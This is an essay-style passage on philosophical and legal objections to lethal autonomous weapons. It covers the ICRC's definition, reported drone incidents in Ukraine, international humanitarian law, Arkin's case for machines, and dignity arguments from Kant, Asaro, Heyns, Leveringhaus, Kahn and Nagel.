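# Expressive and Dignity Objections to Lethal Autonomous Weapons

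## What autonomous weapons are and which objections are at issue

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Much of the debate concerns whether the weapons would make mistakes, such as shooting civilians or failing to notice a surrender. But many people think it would be wrong to let a machine select and kill a human being even if it made no more mistakes than a soldier. The two main arguments for this view are that such killing violates the dignity of the person killed and that it expresses disrespect for that person.

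### How the weapons work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. A person activates the system. Its sensors then measure things such as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and the system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalized description of a type of target. The profile might be the infrared signature, speed and direction of a certain kind of military vehicle. When the readings match, the weapon fires. Because the profile describes a type and not an individual, the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

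None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine has a pressure sensor, and its target profile is anything heavy enough to press it. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes a more elaborate example, the close-in guns that protect warships. A human operator normally identifies incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them, but when too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer picks the targets. An override switch stops the automatic mode. A loitering munition circles over an area until something matches its profile. Israel's Harpy, for instance, searches for a certain type of radar and destroys it, whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school.

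A weapon that steers itself to a target chosen by a person does not count as an autonomous weapon. For example, a pilot might choose an enemy aircraft and launch a missile that homes in on it. Many of the "AI drones" in news reports also work this way.

Some philosophers want a narrower definition. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, counts a weapon as autonomous only if it is complex enough that some uncertainty remains, even when it works perfectly, about what it will attack and why. That excludes the mine and probably the ship's gun. Under the ICRC's definition, however, an anti-personnel mine is an AWS, so anyone who thinks that all machine selection of human targets violates dignity must either accept that mines violate it too or explain how selection by a computer differs morally from selection by a pressure plate. The treaty ban on anti-personnel mines does not settle whether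 they violate dignity, since the ICRC traces that ban to their indiscriminate effects.

### What they attack today

Militaries mostly use AWS against objects. The ICRC reported in 2025 that the typical targets are missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, that the systems are generally used in places without civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the major exception to these limits.

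Both armies in the war in Ukraine now field drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves to them, though fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, according to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026). In two incidents, drones seem to have operated with greater autonomy.

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, has described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a mode for finding and attacking any target in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones sent to inspect the result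 found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. The claim that the autonomous drones killed them rests on that discovery. In the same article, a Ukrainian commander insists that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

In the other incident, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks, and read unencrypted data from drones that had failed to explode. They concluded that the Russian military had programmed only an approximate destination and left software to recognise objects such as propane tanks and steer into them, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites a New York Times report. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian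 drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

Of these incidents, only Chasiv Yar bears directly on the objections that follow. In Zaporizhzhia the software was apparently searching for an object, and the people killed were bystanders. If the account is right, the Chasiv Yar drones worked as an anti-personnel AWS, which is designed or used to target human beings directly. The test would also predate the ICRC's statement that AWS are currently used only against objects.

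### The rules a strike has to satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. In ethics, the part of just war theory called *jus in bello* (justice in the conduct of war) addresses much the same questions. Both allow a soldier to deliberately kill an enemy combatant (roughly, a member of the enemy's fighting forces) who is doing nothing threatening at that moment, which ordinary morality forbids. The permission ends once the combatant is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") through wounds, sickness or surrender.

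The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule gives no weight to the life of the combatant under attack. So if there is something wrong with the way an AWS kills an able-bodied enemy soldier, neither rule covers it.

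The Martens clause might apply to autonomous weapons, because it covers cases that the treaties do not foresee. Its best-known modern version is Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Under that article, people whom no treaty protects in a given case, whether they are fighting or not, still have the protection of international law, whose principles come from three sources: custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The article does not name any weapon or provide a method for finding out what the public conscience dictates. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential call for a ban, treats the clause as a prohibition on weapons that run counter to public conscience, which is a stronger rule than the wording states.

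### Objections from performance and objections in principle

Most objections to autonomous weapons depend on how well the weapons would work, or on what would follow from using them. The most obvious objection is that they would make mistakes about whom to attack. Human Rights Watch doubted that a robot could tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires understanding what a person intends. The ICRC has a similar worry about surrender, because sensor data may look much the same for a soldier putting down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one.

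Accountability is a more awkward case. Horowitz imagines a robot soldier that clears a building and executes noncombatants. The programmer never foresaw the situation and the commander could not reasonably have predicted it, so it is unclear whom to hold responsible. If the objection is that nobody in practice is held responsible for the deaths, better rules might fix it. Armies could hold the commander liable, as they generally do for crimes by human subordinates, though Horowitz grants that this may be unfair to a commander whose machine malfunctioned. The gap is also not unique to AWS. No one was personally held to account when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

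Another objection is that autonomous weapons could escalate conflicts. Horowitz suggests that rival systems might interact in ways nobody planned, as trading algorithms did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Sparrow adds that leaders may go to war more readily when none of their own troops are at risk, but points out that this applies equally to remotely piloted drones.

All these objections are serious and may well justify strict regulation, but better sensors would weaken some of them and better liability rules would weaken others. An in-principle objection, by contrast, would still hold if the weapon performed as well as human soldiers or better. Such an objection need not be absolute, since one can think that every killing by an AWS involves a wrong but that some other consideration occasionally outweighs it.

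The in-principle objections at issue here are the dignity objection and the expressive objection. The dignity objection is that killing a person with an AWS violates that person's dignity, whatever the other effects of the attack. The lawyer Christof Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro have both defended versions of it. The expressive objection is that using an AWS against people is wrong because of the attitude towards them that it expresses. People often make both claims together, and "disrespect" can describe either, but the first is about what happens to the victim and the second is about the meaning of what the attacker does.

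Suppose an army uses an autonomous weapon in secret, and nobody outside the army, including the man the weapon kills, ever learns that a machine selected him. The dignity objection, if it is sound, applies just as it would if the use were public. The expressive objection is harder to defend in this case, because its defender has to explain how an act can express something when almost nobody is in a position to understand it, though there may be a good explanation.

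### The matched case

A pair of hypothetical strikes, here called the matched case, helps to separate the in-principle objections from the rest. In both strikes, the same type of missile hits a combatant who is neither wounded nor surrendering, and his suffering and the risk to nearby civilians are the same. In one, a pilot selects him as the target. In the other, a commander has activated an AWS over the area, and the system selects him because he fits its target profile. An objection that gives no grounds for distinguishing the two strikes is about outcomes. If it does give such grounds, it may be an in-principle objection, though its defender still has to show that the difference matters morally.

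The two cases must match in the risk before the strike as well as the damage afterwards, because an unreliable machine that happens to hit the right man once is still unreliable. The pilot also fires in the matched case. Horowitz notes the argument that a human soldier might take pity on a lawful target where a robot would carry out its order. If mercy matters because fewer people die, that is an argument about outcomes, which are equal by stipulation in the matched case. Someone could instead hold that it matters that somebody could have spared the target, even though nobody did. That claim still applies when outcomes are equal, and it belongs among the objections in principle.

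The matched case is meant to separate objections based on risk from other objections, and it can do that even if no army could stage it. The comparison may be unrealistic, since the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage real combat in which using AWS against persons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. But if the two strikes seem equally acceptable, then whatever is wrong with AWS lies in the risks, and opponents should argue about those.

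One sceptical answer to the matched case comes from Horowitz, who sees no significant ethical difference, at the level of a single munition, between an autonomous weapon, a semi-autonomous one and arguably even a bullet, since in each case a person decides to launch it on what is presumably sufficient information. This is accurate in that someone did activate the AWS, but the commander chose an area, a period and a profile, whereas the pilot chose this man. The dignity and expressive objections have to show that this difference matters morally.

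### Arkin's case for the machines

The matched case assumes that machines and soldiers pose the same risk to civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the risks will eventually differ, because machines could break the rules of war less often than soldiers do. If he is right, refusing to use autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths.

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may eventually have better sensors than a human. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and a robot need not share this tendency, which may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can combine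 information from many sources faster than a person can. And a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their violations, which might deter some of them.

The other half of the argument is the record of human soldiers. Arkin draws on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq:

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
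| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |

Around 10% of the troops admitted to mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking people when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The figures on dignity cast doubt on the assumption that a human decision to kill is a respectful one.

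They show that soldiers fall short, but not that machines would do better. Some of the advantages Arkin lists also do not require autonomy. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is in no physical danger and can also wait, yet Arkin acknowledges that abuses occur with these aircraft too. His view in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* is that machines can ultimately outperform soldiers in obeying IHL, especially in narrow and well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium on deployment in the meantime. He lists recognising who is *hors de combat* among the unsolved problems, and the ICRC still regarded it as unsolved in 2025. He concludes that if machines do come to outperform soldiers, there may be a moral imperative to use them.

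Sparrow allows that an AWS might eventually prove more reliable than a person in restricted settings such as anti-submarine warfare, where there are few civilian targets, and air combat, where it is relatively easy to tell military aircraft from civilian ones. But he rejects typical human performance as the standard. A soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others typically kill three. We expect full compliance from people even though they seldom achieve it, and Sparrow argues that settling for a better average assumes that only the number of civilian deaths matters.

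This reply shows that Arkin's argument does not settle the question alone, but it does not resolve the problem that rejecting the machines could mean more civilian deaths. Suppose that an army must choose between soldiers who will wrongly kill three civilians and machines that will wrongly kill two, and that it can achieve the same military aim either way. Someone who treats a principled objection to the machines as decisive must be prepared to tell the third civilian's family that the death was acceptable for the sake of having human beings select the targets. The death is harder to justify because the people whose dignity the objection is meant to protect are mostly enemy combatants whom the army may lawfully kill anyway, whereas nobody had any right to kill the civilian.

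## The claim that machines treat their targets as objects

Accepting the dignity objection may lead to more civilian deaths, so the objection has to identify a serious wrong. Its defenders locate that wrong in what happens to the person killed, but they explain it in different ways. Some think that the weapon treats the person as a thing. Others object that nobody capable of mercy decides on the death, or that the weapon reduces the person to data. These arguments rely on different senses of "dignity", and a reply to one may not answer the others.

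### What "dignity" means

"Dignity" can refer to a person's inherent worth. Immanuel Kant held that people have a worth beyond any price because they can recognise moral principles and act on them. The word can also refer to a status, something like a rank, that gives its holder claims on other people. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron takes this view, and thinks that modern societies try to give everyone the standing that only nobles once had. In everyday speech, the word often refers to how someone is treated, as when we say that guards stripped a prisoner of his dignity.

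Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, uses an example from the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt to show why these senses need separating. People say that the concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that every human being has a dignity nobody can take away. Both statements can be true if the first is about treatment and the second about worth. No weapon can remove a person's inherent worth, so an attack can violate dignity only by treating someone in a way that their worth or status forbids. Anyone making the objection therefore has to say what that treatment is and why a human attacker does not also inflict it.

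### Treating a person as a thing

One version of the objection comes from Kant's ethics. It can be called the object argument:

1. Every human being has inherent worth, and it is wrong to treat a being with such worth as a mere thing.
2. Programming a machine to select and kill a person treats that person as a mere thing.
3. So killing a person with an AWS violates that person's dignity.

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn wrote in 2013 that anyone who programs a robot to kill people treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". The philosopher and diplomat Ariadna Pop quotes them in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which gives her own views. Johnson and Axinn accept that machines kill people by accident, and object only to programming them to kill. Heyns similarly argues that the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and has no human enemy to appeal to.

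In *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen uses Kant's ideas of dignity both as a status that carries rights and duties and as respectful treatment. Ulgen argues that AWS deny the equality of persons because one side's combatants escape physical danger while the danger to their targets grows. According to Sharkey, Ulgen also points to the burns that some missiles cause and the psychological harm to civilians living under threat. These objections apply whether a human or a machine selects the target. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is as safe as the commander of an AWS, and in the matched case the missile does the same thing to both victims.

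The object argument therefore rests on the claim that programming a machine to kill someone treats him as a thing. For Kant, using a person merely as a means is one way of doing that. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) tests this claim on three imaginary attackers. Tim bombs civilians to scare the enemy into surrender. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Only Tim uses the deaths as a means, since Tom's attack would work just as well if nobody lived near the factory. Tam programs an AWS to kill civilians. Both Tam and Tim violate the civilians' dignity, and they differ only in their choice of weapon. Combatants are a harder case because, under just war theory, armies may kill them as a means to victory. If killing them for that purpose treats them as things, then the pilot in the matched case also treats them as things.

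Pop considers whether another account of dignity would help. If dignity rests on our capacity to make our own choices, an AWS attacks dignity by killing someone, but so does every other weapon. Waldron's idea of dignity as rank looks more promising, because being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. But Pop points out that death from an animal or a virus would then also violate dignity, which she finds counterintuitive. A defender could answer that the insult comes from whoever sends the lower being, and normally nobody sends a virus. The defender would then have to explain why the machine counts as the killer rather than as the commander's tool.

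The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that people stretch the concept of dignity too far. As Sharkey reports, he objects to applying it to the human species as a whole, to equating it with all of morality, and to using it merely to express an emotional reaction. He thinks that dignity belongs to individuals and implies a short list of basic rights:

- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt;
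- to have a minimum of freedom of action and decision;
- to receive support in severe need;
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering;
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and with severe harm or the risk of it.

On this account, being killed by an AWS is not humiliating in itself. Birnbacher does think that AWS could violate the dignity of civilians who live in dread of them, since the weapons are unpredictable and bad at telling civilians from fighters. But remotely controlled drones can cause the same dread. He largely sets combatants aside because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. This is his weakest point, because many conscripts cannot opt out, and knowing the risks of war does not give the enemy permission to degrade anyone.

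His complaint about the species also has an answer. Sharkey notes that each delegation of a decision to kill might violate the dignity of the particular person killed, so the objection need not mention humanity as a whole. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why delegating the decision would violate that person's dignity.

Bernhard Koch, a philosopher at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, argues in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* (Ethik und Militär) that anyone who kills a person should at least be aware of killing a human being. A machine without consciousness cannot be aware of that, and for it, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones. Anyone who uses such a machine has chosen a technology that bypasses the recognition a human being requires.

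Koch admits that this argument is shaky and rests on an intuition. The commander in the matched case knows that the system will kill human beings, so Koch needs the stronger claim that someone must recognise this particular man before he dies. This claim turns the object argument into an argument about who makes the decision.

### A decision by someone who could show mercy

The deliberation argument makes that claim directly:

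1. Every person has a right that nobody kill him unless someone who can grasp the value of his life, and could choose to spare him, has decided on his death.
2. A machine can neither grasp the value of a life nor choose mercy.
3. When an AWS selects a person, no human being decides on that person's death.
4. So killing a person with an AWS violates a right that belongs to his dignity.

This argument works only if dignity means a status that grounds rights. Inherent worth is not enough, because someone can believe that a man's life has great worth without believing that he has a right to a particular kind of decision about it.

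Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that individuals, armies and states have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless human beings have determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He bases this duty on the rights to life and due process. He also thinks that IHL presupposes human judgement because its rules, unlike those of chess, need interpretation. For example, a soldier deciding whether a civilian has joined the fighting must judge whether the civilian's actions cause enough harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other.

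In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns asks whether it would be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they complied with IHL and saved lives overall. If it would, he argues, no level of technical competence could justify using them. His argument rests on the belief that a human being somewhere must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he writes, and so should not have power over life and death. He notes that we let machines act as line umpires but not as judges in court. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of a human life because it is not a living being.

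Leveringhaus replies that a human does decide, because the person who programs the weapon makes the macro-choice to kill enemy combatants. The machine makes only a micro-choice about which of them to attack. He doubts that the micro-choice violates anyone's dignity, because soldiers also kill combatants without choosing between them, for instance with mortar fire. He adds that the deliberation argument belongs to an ethical tradition in which whether a killing is permissible depends on the killer's state of mind. In a rival tradition, it depends only on whether the target is liable to attack, so the machine's lack of understanding does not matter.

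Even if the killer's state of mind matters, soldiers in modern war may already kill without considering the value of their targets' lives. Leveringhaus gives the example of the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war. They flew to a set of coordinates, released their bombs and went home without seeing the people below. He finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was at the front of their minds.

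Dan Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, criticises Asaro's related claim that people about to be killed deserve a valid reason. IHL imposes no duty to give one. Combatants may kill each other without explanation, and civilians who die in a lawful, proportionate attack are unlikely to know the reason for it. A defender of the claim can reply that someone must have a good reason, even if the victim never hears it. But the commander of the AWS then has the same reason as a pilot would, that the target is an enemy combatant whose death serves a military purpose.

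Saxon thinks that autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of living people instead. He argues that reasoning is a human need, and that people who hand difficult moral decisions to fast machines lose the chance to develop and use their own judgement. Heyns also believes that autonomous weapons compromise the dignity of those in whose name they kill. These arguments may be a good reason for armies to keep people involved, but they do not show that the attack wrongs the person it kills.

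Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks what the machine lacks. He imagines an advanced AWS that makes protecting human life its highest goal, risks destruction rather than fire unnecessarily, and weighs human life more carefully than many exhausted soldiers do. If critics would still object to it, he argues, their real complaint is that it lacks consciousness, or subjective experience. In his view, consciousness also gives people dignity, because each person has their own point of view and is not a background character in someone else's life. On this account, a machine that can calculate how to preserve such a being still cannot appreciate what it is like to be one.

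This makes the objection more precise, but Haiden argues that the usual reasons for it do not prove that killing by a non-conscious machine necessarily violates dignity. One reason is that the victim cannot plead with a machine. Haiden replies that designers could program an AWS to stop when people lay down their weapons, and that surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to soldiers who may torture or kill their prisoners. This is a good answer about surrender, provided that engineers can solve the recognition problem, but it is less convincing about mercy. A man who pleads for his life without surrendering is asking for something the law does not require, and a machine that follows rules can grant it only if its designers allowed for it.

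Haiden finds it more promising to say that using such a weapon signals disrespect. He compares this to a newspaper slighting a pianist by sending a critic with no appreciation of music. But he thinks people can interpret such signals in more than one way, so this argument does not settle the matter either.

Two further cases challenge the deliberation argument. In one, a soldier shoots a lawful target out of hatred for the man's people and never considers sparing him. In the other, a soldier trained to fire at sudden movement kills a lawful target by reflex. If dignity requires the killer to deliberate about the value of the victim's life, both soldiers violate it, and so does much ordinary combat. If it requires only the capacity to deliberate, both soldiers meet the requirement and the machine does not.

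In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) accept that human beings constantly fall short of the standards we set for them, but say that the danger of AWS is that they lack the capacity to meet those standards. It is hard to see how this capacity helps a man whom a hateful soldier shoots, since the soldier did not use it. If anything, this man seems to suffer a greater indignity than a machine's target, because his killer, unlike the machine, despised him.

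Defenders of this claim would do better to focus on the commander. Soldiers might hold their fire, and the army can train and punish them. A commander who sends an AWS instead ensures that, once it is running, nobody will be able to spare the person it selects. That difference is real, but it lies in how the commander set up the attack rather than in the mind of the killer.

Suppose a combatant is shelling a crowded hospital, and killing him is the only way to stop him. No human deliberator would have spared him. If people have a right to a chance of mercy, an AWS that kills him deprives him of nothing, because he had no chance. But if they have a right to human deliberation, whatever its outcome, the AWS does deprive him of that. Asaro's appeal to due process offers one possible reason why this matters, since a defendant has a right to a trial even when the evidence makes a conviction certain.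 However, a trial lets the defendant answer the charge, whereas human soldiers may kill enemy combatants for being combatants, without asking what they have done. The analogy therefore requires a right to individual judgement that combatants do not have.

Leveringhaus's Argument from Human Agency avoids this difficulty because it does not claim that the victim has any such right. It relies instead on a human being's ability to refuse an order. Soldiers have often declined to fire at an enemy they could lawfully kill, and Leveringhaus thinks that pity and mercy make it morally desirable to spare people even when killing them is permissible. Once an AWS has selected its target, however, it will attack, so nobody can revise the decision.

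Leveringhaus's argument applies to the matched case, because the pilot could have held fire at the last moment. It also applies to the man shelling the hospital, though mercy would be a mistake there. It is weaker than a dignity objection in that Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, whereas Heyns treats the wrongness of machine killing as overriding. The weaker claim is easier to defend. Adam Saxton (2016) points out in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* that acts of compassion in war go beyond what morality requires, so their absence does not by itself make a killing unjust.

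### Sorting people by data

Renic and Schwarz also object to the way in which an AWS identifies people. Their data argument goes roughly like this:

1. To treat a person with dignity, an attacker must use a process that can recognise him as a subject and weigh everything that bears on whether he is liable to attack.
2. An AWS selects people by matching data about them to a category, and can do neither of these things.
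3. So an AWS treats the people it selects without dignity, even if its missile does no more damage than a pilot's would.

On this view, dignity concerns how people are treated. The wrong lies in the process of targeting, not in its physical effect. Renic and Schwarz give this answer to the objection that a drone with a human operator may carry an identical missile.

They mean weapons that use AI. An image-recognition system represents a picture as an array of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. Engineers train the system on images with labels such as "enemy", and it learns which features help predict the label. Given a new image, it produces a category and a confidence percentage. A weapon might also use data on people's behaviour to separate normal patterns from threatening ones. Someone could then become a target because of statistical associations that have little to do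 with who he is or what he intends, and he would have no way of knowing how the system had classified him.

Renic and Schwarz support the argument with a history of systematic killing. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by body count, and soldiers could treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy. An intelligence source said of the people American drones hunted that "they're just a 'selector' to an analyst". Renic and Schwarz do not equate AWS with the worst atrocities, but they think the weapons would strengthen the same tendencies.

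In both examples, though, people chose the targets and fired. The history is good evidence that categories and quotas can make people careless about killing. It does not show that the harm comes from letting a machine select the targets. If AWS did make armies more careless, that would be a strong objection to them, but an objection about outcomes.

IHL also sorts people into categories. The pilot in the matched case may identify his target from a uniform, a position and a shape on a screen. Renic and Schwarz can reply that a human might notice something the category leaves out. Sharkey mentions insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles. But if such a fact shows the person is not a lawful target, a machine that misses it is inaccurate, and the matched case assumes equal accuracy. If the fact only gives the pilot a reason to spare a lawful target, it matters because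 of mercy. The remaining requirement, that the process recognise the person as a subject, leads back to the deliberation argument.

Koch also argues that anyone who objects to reducing people to data points must object to other military systems that do the same, and that armies already using those systems successfully are unlikely to agree. Those armies may be wrong, so this does not refute the objection, but it does mean that a ban on AWS alone would not stop militaries from reducing people to data points.

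### Whether the objection singles out autonomous weapons

Saxton asks whether infantrymen mown down by machine guns in the mud of the First World War died with substantially more dignity than soldiers killed by an autonomous gun would. The comparison is a useful warning against idealising death at human hands. But both deaths could be terrible and still involve different wrongs.

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises two other objections in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. One is that the modern idea of dignity is recent and still unsettled. The word appears in neither the American Declaration of Independence nor the Constitution, and English speakers rarely used it to mean the unearned worth of every human being until well into the twentieth century. This objection is weak because, as Sharkey notes, people also took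 a long time to recognize that slavery is an affront to human dignity.

Baker also objects that violations would often be invisible. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remotely controlled modes. When such a weapon kills someone, only the person who set the switch will know whether the killing violated the victim's dignity. Baker compares this to a peeping Tom who never gets caught, and accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation. But he thinks hidden violations are an uncomfortable basis for regulating war, because the laws and ethics of war focus almost entirely on physical harm.

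One exception to that focus is that international criminal law also punishes "outrages upon personal dignity", as Saxon's discussion of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia shows. But the tribunal held that murder is not in itself such an outrage, so the law does not assume that a wrongful killing also violates the victim's dignity.

Sharkey supports a ban and thinks that AWS compromise human dignity, but she concludes that they are not unique in doing so. For example, she applies the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires, and finds that AWS would damage at least four: living a life of normal length, moving freely, developing emotionally without fear and anxiety, and having control over one's environment. But other weapons damage these too. People also disagree about what dignity means, so she would use the dignity argument only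 alongside others, and she finds arguments about the machines' technical limits more convincing.

Some defenders want to give dignity more weight than this. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue for putting it first. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (2017), propose combining arguments from principle and from consequences, with priority to principle when they conflict. These defenders can accept Sharkey's finding and say that the other weapons are wrong as well. But if most weapons violate dignity, the objection becomes an argument for pacifism, as Leveringhaus observes. To support a special rule for AWS, defenders have to identify a wrong that the pilot in the matched case does not commit.

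### Kahn's rival standard

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, agrees that AWS raise a question of dignity but rejects the view that dignity always forbids them. He proposes that an action in a just war meets the basic standard of respect for human dignity if and only if:

1. the action is militarily necessary;
2. it involves a distinction between combatants and non-combatants;
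3. it does not target non-combatants for harm; and
4. it minimises all incidental harm to non-combatants.

Kahn thinks an AWS meets this standard if and only if it is "functionally isomorphic" with a responsible combatant, meaning that its conduct matches that of such a combatant, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it. Kahn connects the standard to dignity through personal autonomy. Non-combatants have chosen not to fight and have left themselves nearly defenceless, and an attacker who ignores the distinction between them and combatants treats them as if they could not make that choice.

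Kahn imagines an officer called Gamma who needs to capture a position in a just war. Gamma believes that the only soldiers available would fail to spare non-combatants, but has machines that can identify combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks that dignity permits Gamma to use the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of non-combatants. He thinks this remains true even if well-behaved soldiers become available, as long as the machines are better still at telling combatants from non-combatants. Kahn wrote in 2022 that machines this good did not yet exist.

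Kahn also considers whether using an AWS expresses contempt for the combatants it kills. He distinguishes basic dignity, which torture and enslavement violate, from non-basic dignity, which covers less fundamental wrongs. He argues that failing to protect non-combatants probably violates their basic dignity, while contempt for combatants more plausibly violates non-basic dignity. His Priority Hypothesis is that preventing a basic violation comes first, even if doing so allows a non-basic one. This hypothesis supports using machines that will wrongly kill two civilians over soldiers who will wrongly kill three.

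That is a reasonable answer to the problem of the third civilian, but Kahn does not argue for the ranking at length, and his standard offers combatants very little. Three of its conditions concern the treatment of non-combatants, and the other only rules out unnecessary attacks. Someone who thinks an enemy soldier has a right to a human decision will say Kahn has left it out. The comparison with a responsible combatant raises the same issue, because a responsible combatant sometimes spares a lawful target out of pity. If an AWS has to match that behaviour as well, the standard is much harder to meet than the four conditions alone.

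The two strikes in the matched case either both meet Kahn's basic standard or both fail it, since none of its conditions concerns who or what selects the target. But this does not make them equally acceptable on his view. No civilian's safety depends on the choice between them, so the Priority Hypothesis gives no reason to prefer the AWS. If using the AWS expresses contempt for the man it kills, it violates his dignity, and even a non-basic violation would be a reason to leave the strike to the pilot. Kahn grants for the sake of argument that using it does express contempt.

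## Respect as a relation between the person who kills and the person killed

If using an AWS expresses contempt for the combatants it kills, one possible explanation is that killing in war is a relation between two people, and an attacker who lets a machine select the target does not take part in that relation. The philosopher Thomas Nagel developed this relational view of killing in an essay written during the Vietnam War, and Sparrow later applied it to autonomous weapons.

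### Nagel on hostility between persons

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) tries to explain why some acts in war are wrong even when they would prevent something worse. He contrasts utilitarianism, which gives priority to what will happen and so requires us to choose the lesser evil, with absolutism, which gives priority to what we do to people. Absolutism forbids some acts, such as murder and torture, whatever the results. Nagel's absolutism, unlike pacifism, allows soldiers to kill, so he has to explain how a soldier can shoot at a man and still treat him as a person.

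Nagel holds that hostility is a personal relation and must suit its target. An attacker must be able to justify what he does by pointing to something about the person he attacks. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you can argue about the fare, but it would be inappropriate to mock his accent or flatten one of his tyres. A candidate who blackmails an opponent over his wife's alcoholism is fighting dirty, because her drinking has nothing to do with why the opponent should lose the election. Nagel thinks armies can fight clean or dirty in the same sense.

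He tentatively states the principle behind these examples, which is that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should show an attitude to that person and not just to the situation, and that person should be able to recognise the attitude and see himself as its object. If the attacker has no such attitude and is merely taking the easiest path to some goal, the attack becomes a bureaucratic operation on the victim.

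Suppose a soldier fires a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at his position. Nagel thinks the soldier is treating the man as a human being, odd as that sounds, because he is responding to the danger the man poses. The soldier could instead shoot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him. They threaten nobody, and the soldier would be using them to get at the man. Nagel sees the bombing of Hiroshima as the same act on a larger scale.

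This is how Nagel justifies the distinction between combatants and civilians. He takes "innocent" in war to mean currently harmless, not morally blameless. We may kill a conscript who deeply regrets driving his tank towards us, but not a wicked hairdresser in an enemy city who supports everything his government does. Munitions workers contribute to the threat an army poses, but farmers who feed the army support the soldiers only as human beings, so attacking the farmers is wrong. Nagel uses the same reasoning to condemn some weapons. Dumdum bullets, which cause far worse wounds than are needed to stop a soldier, attack the man and not just the soldier.

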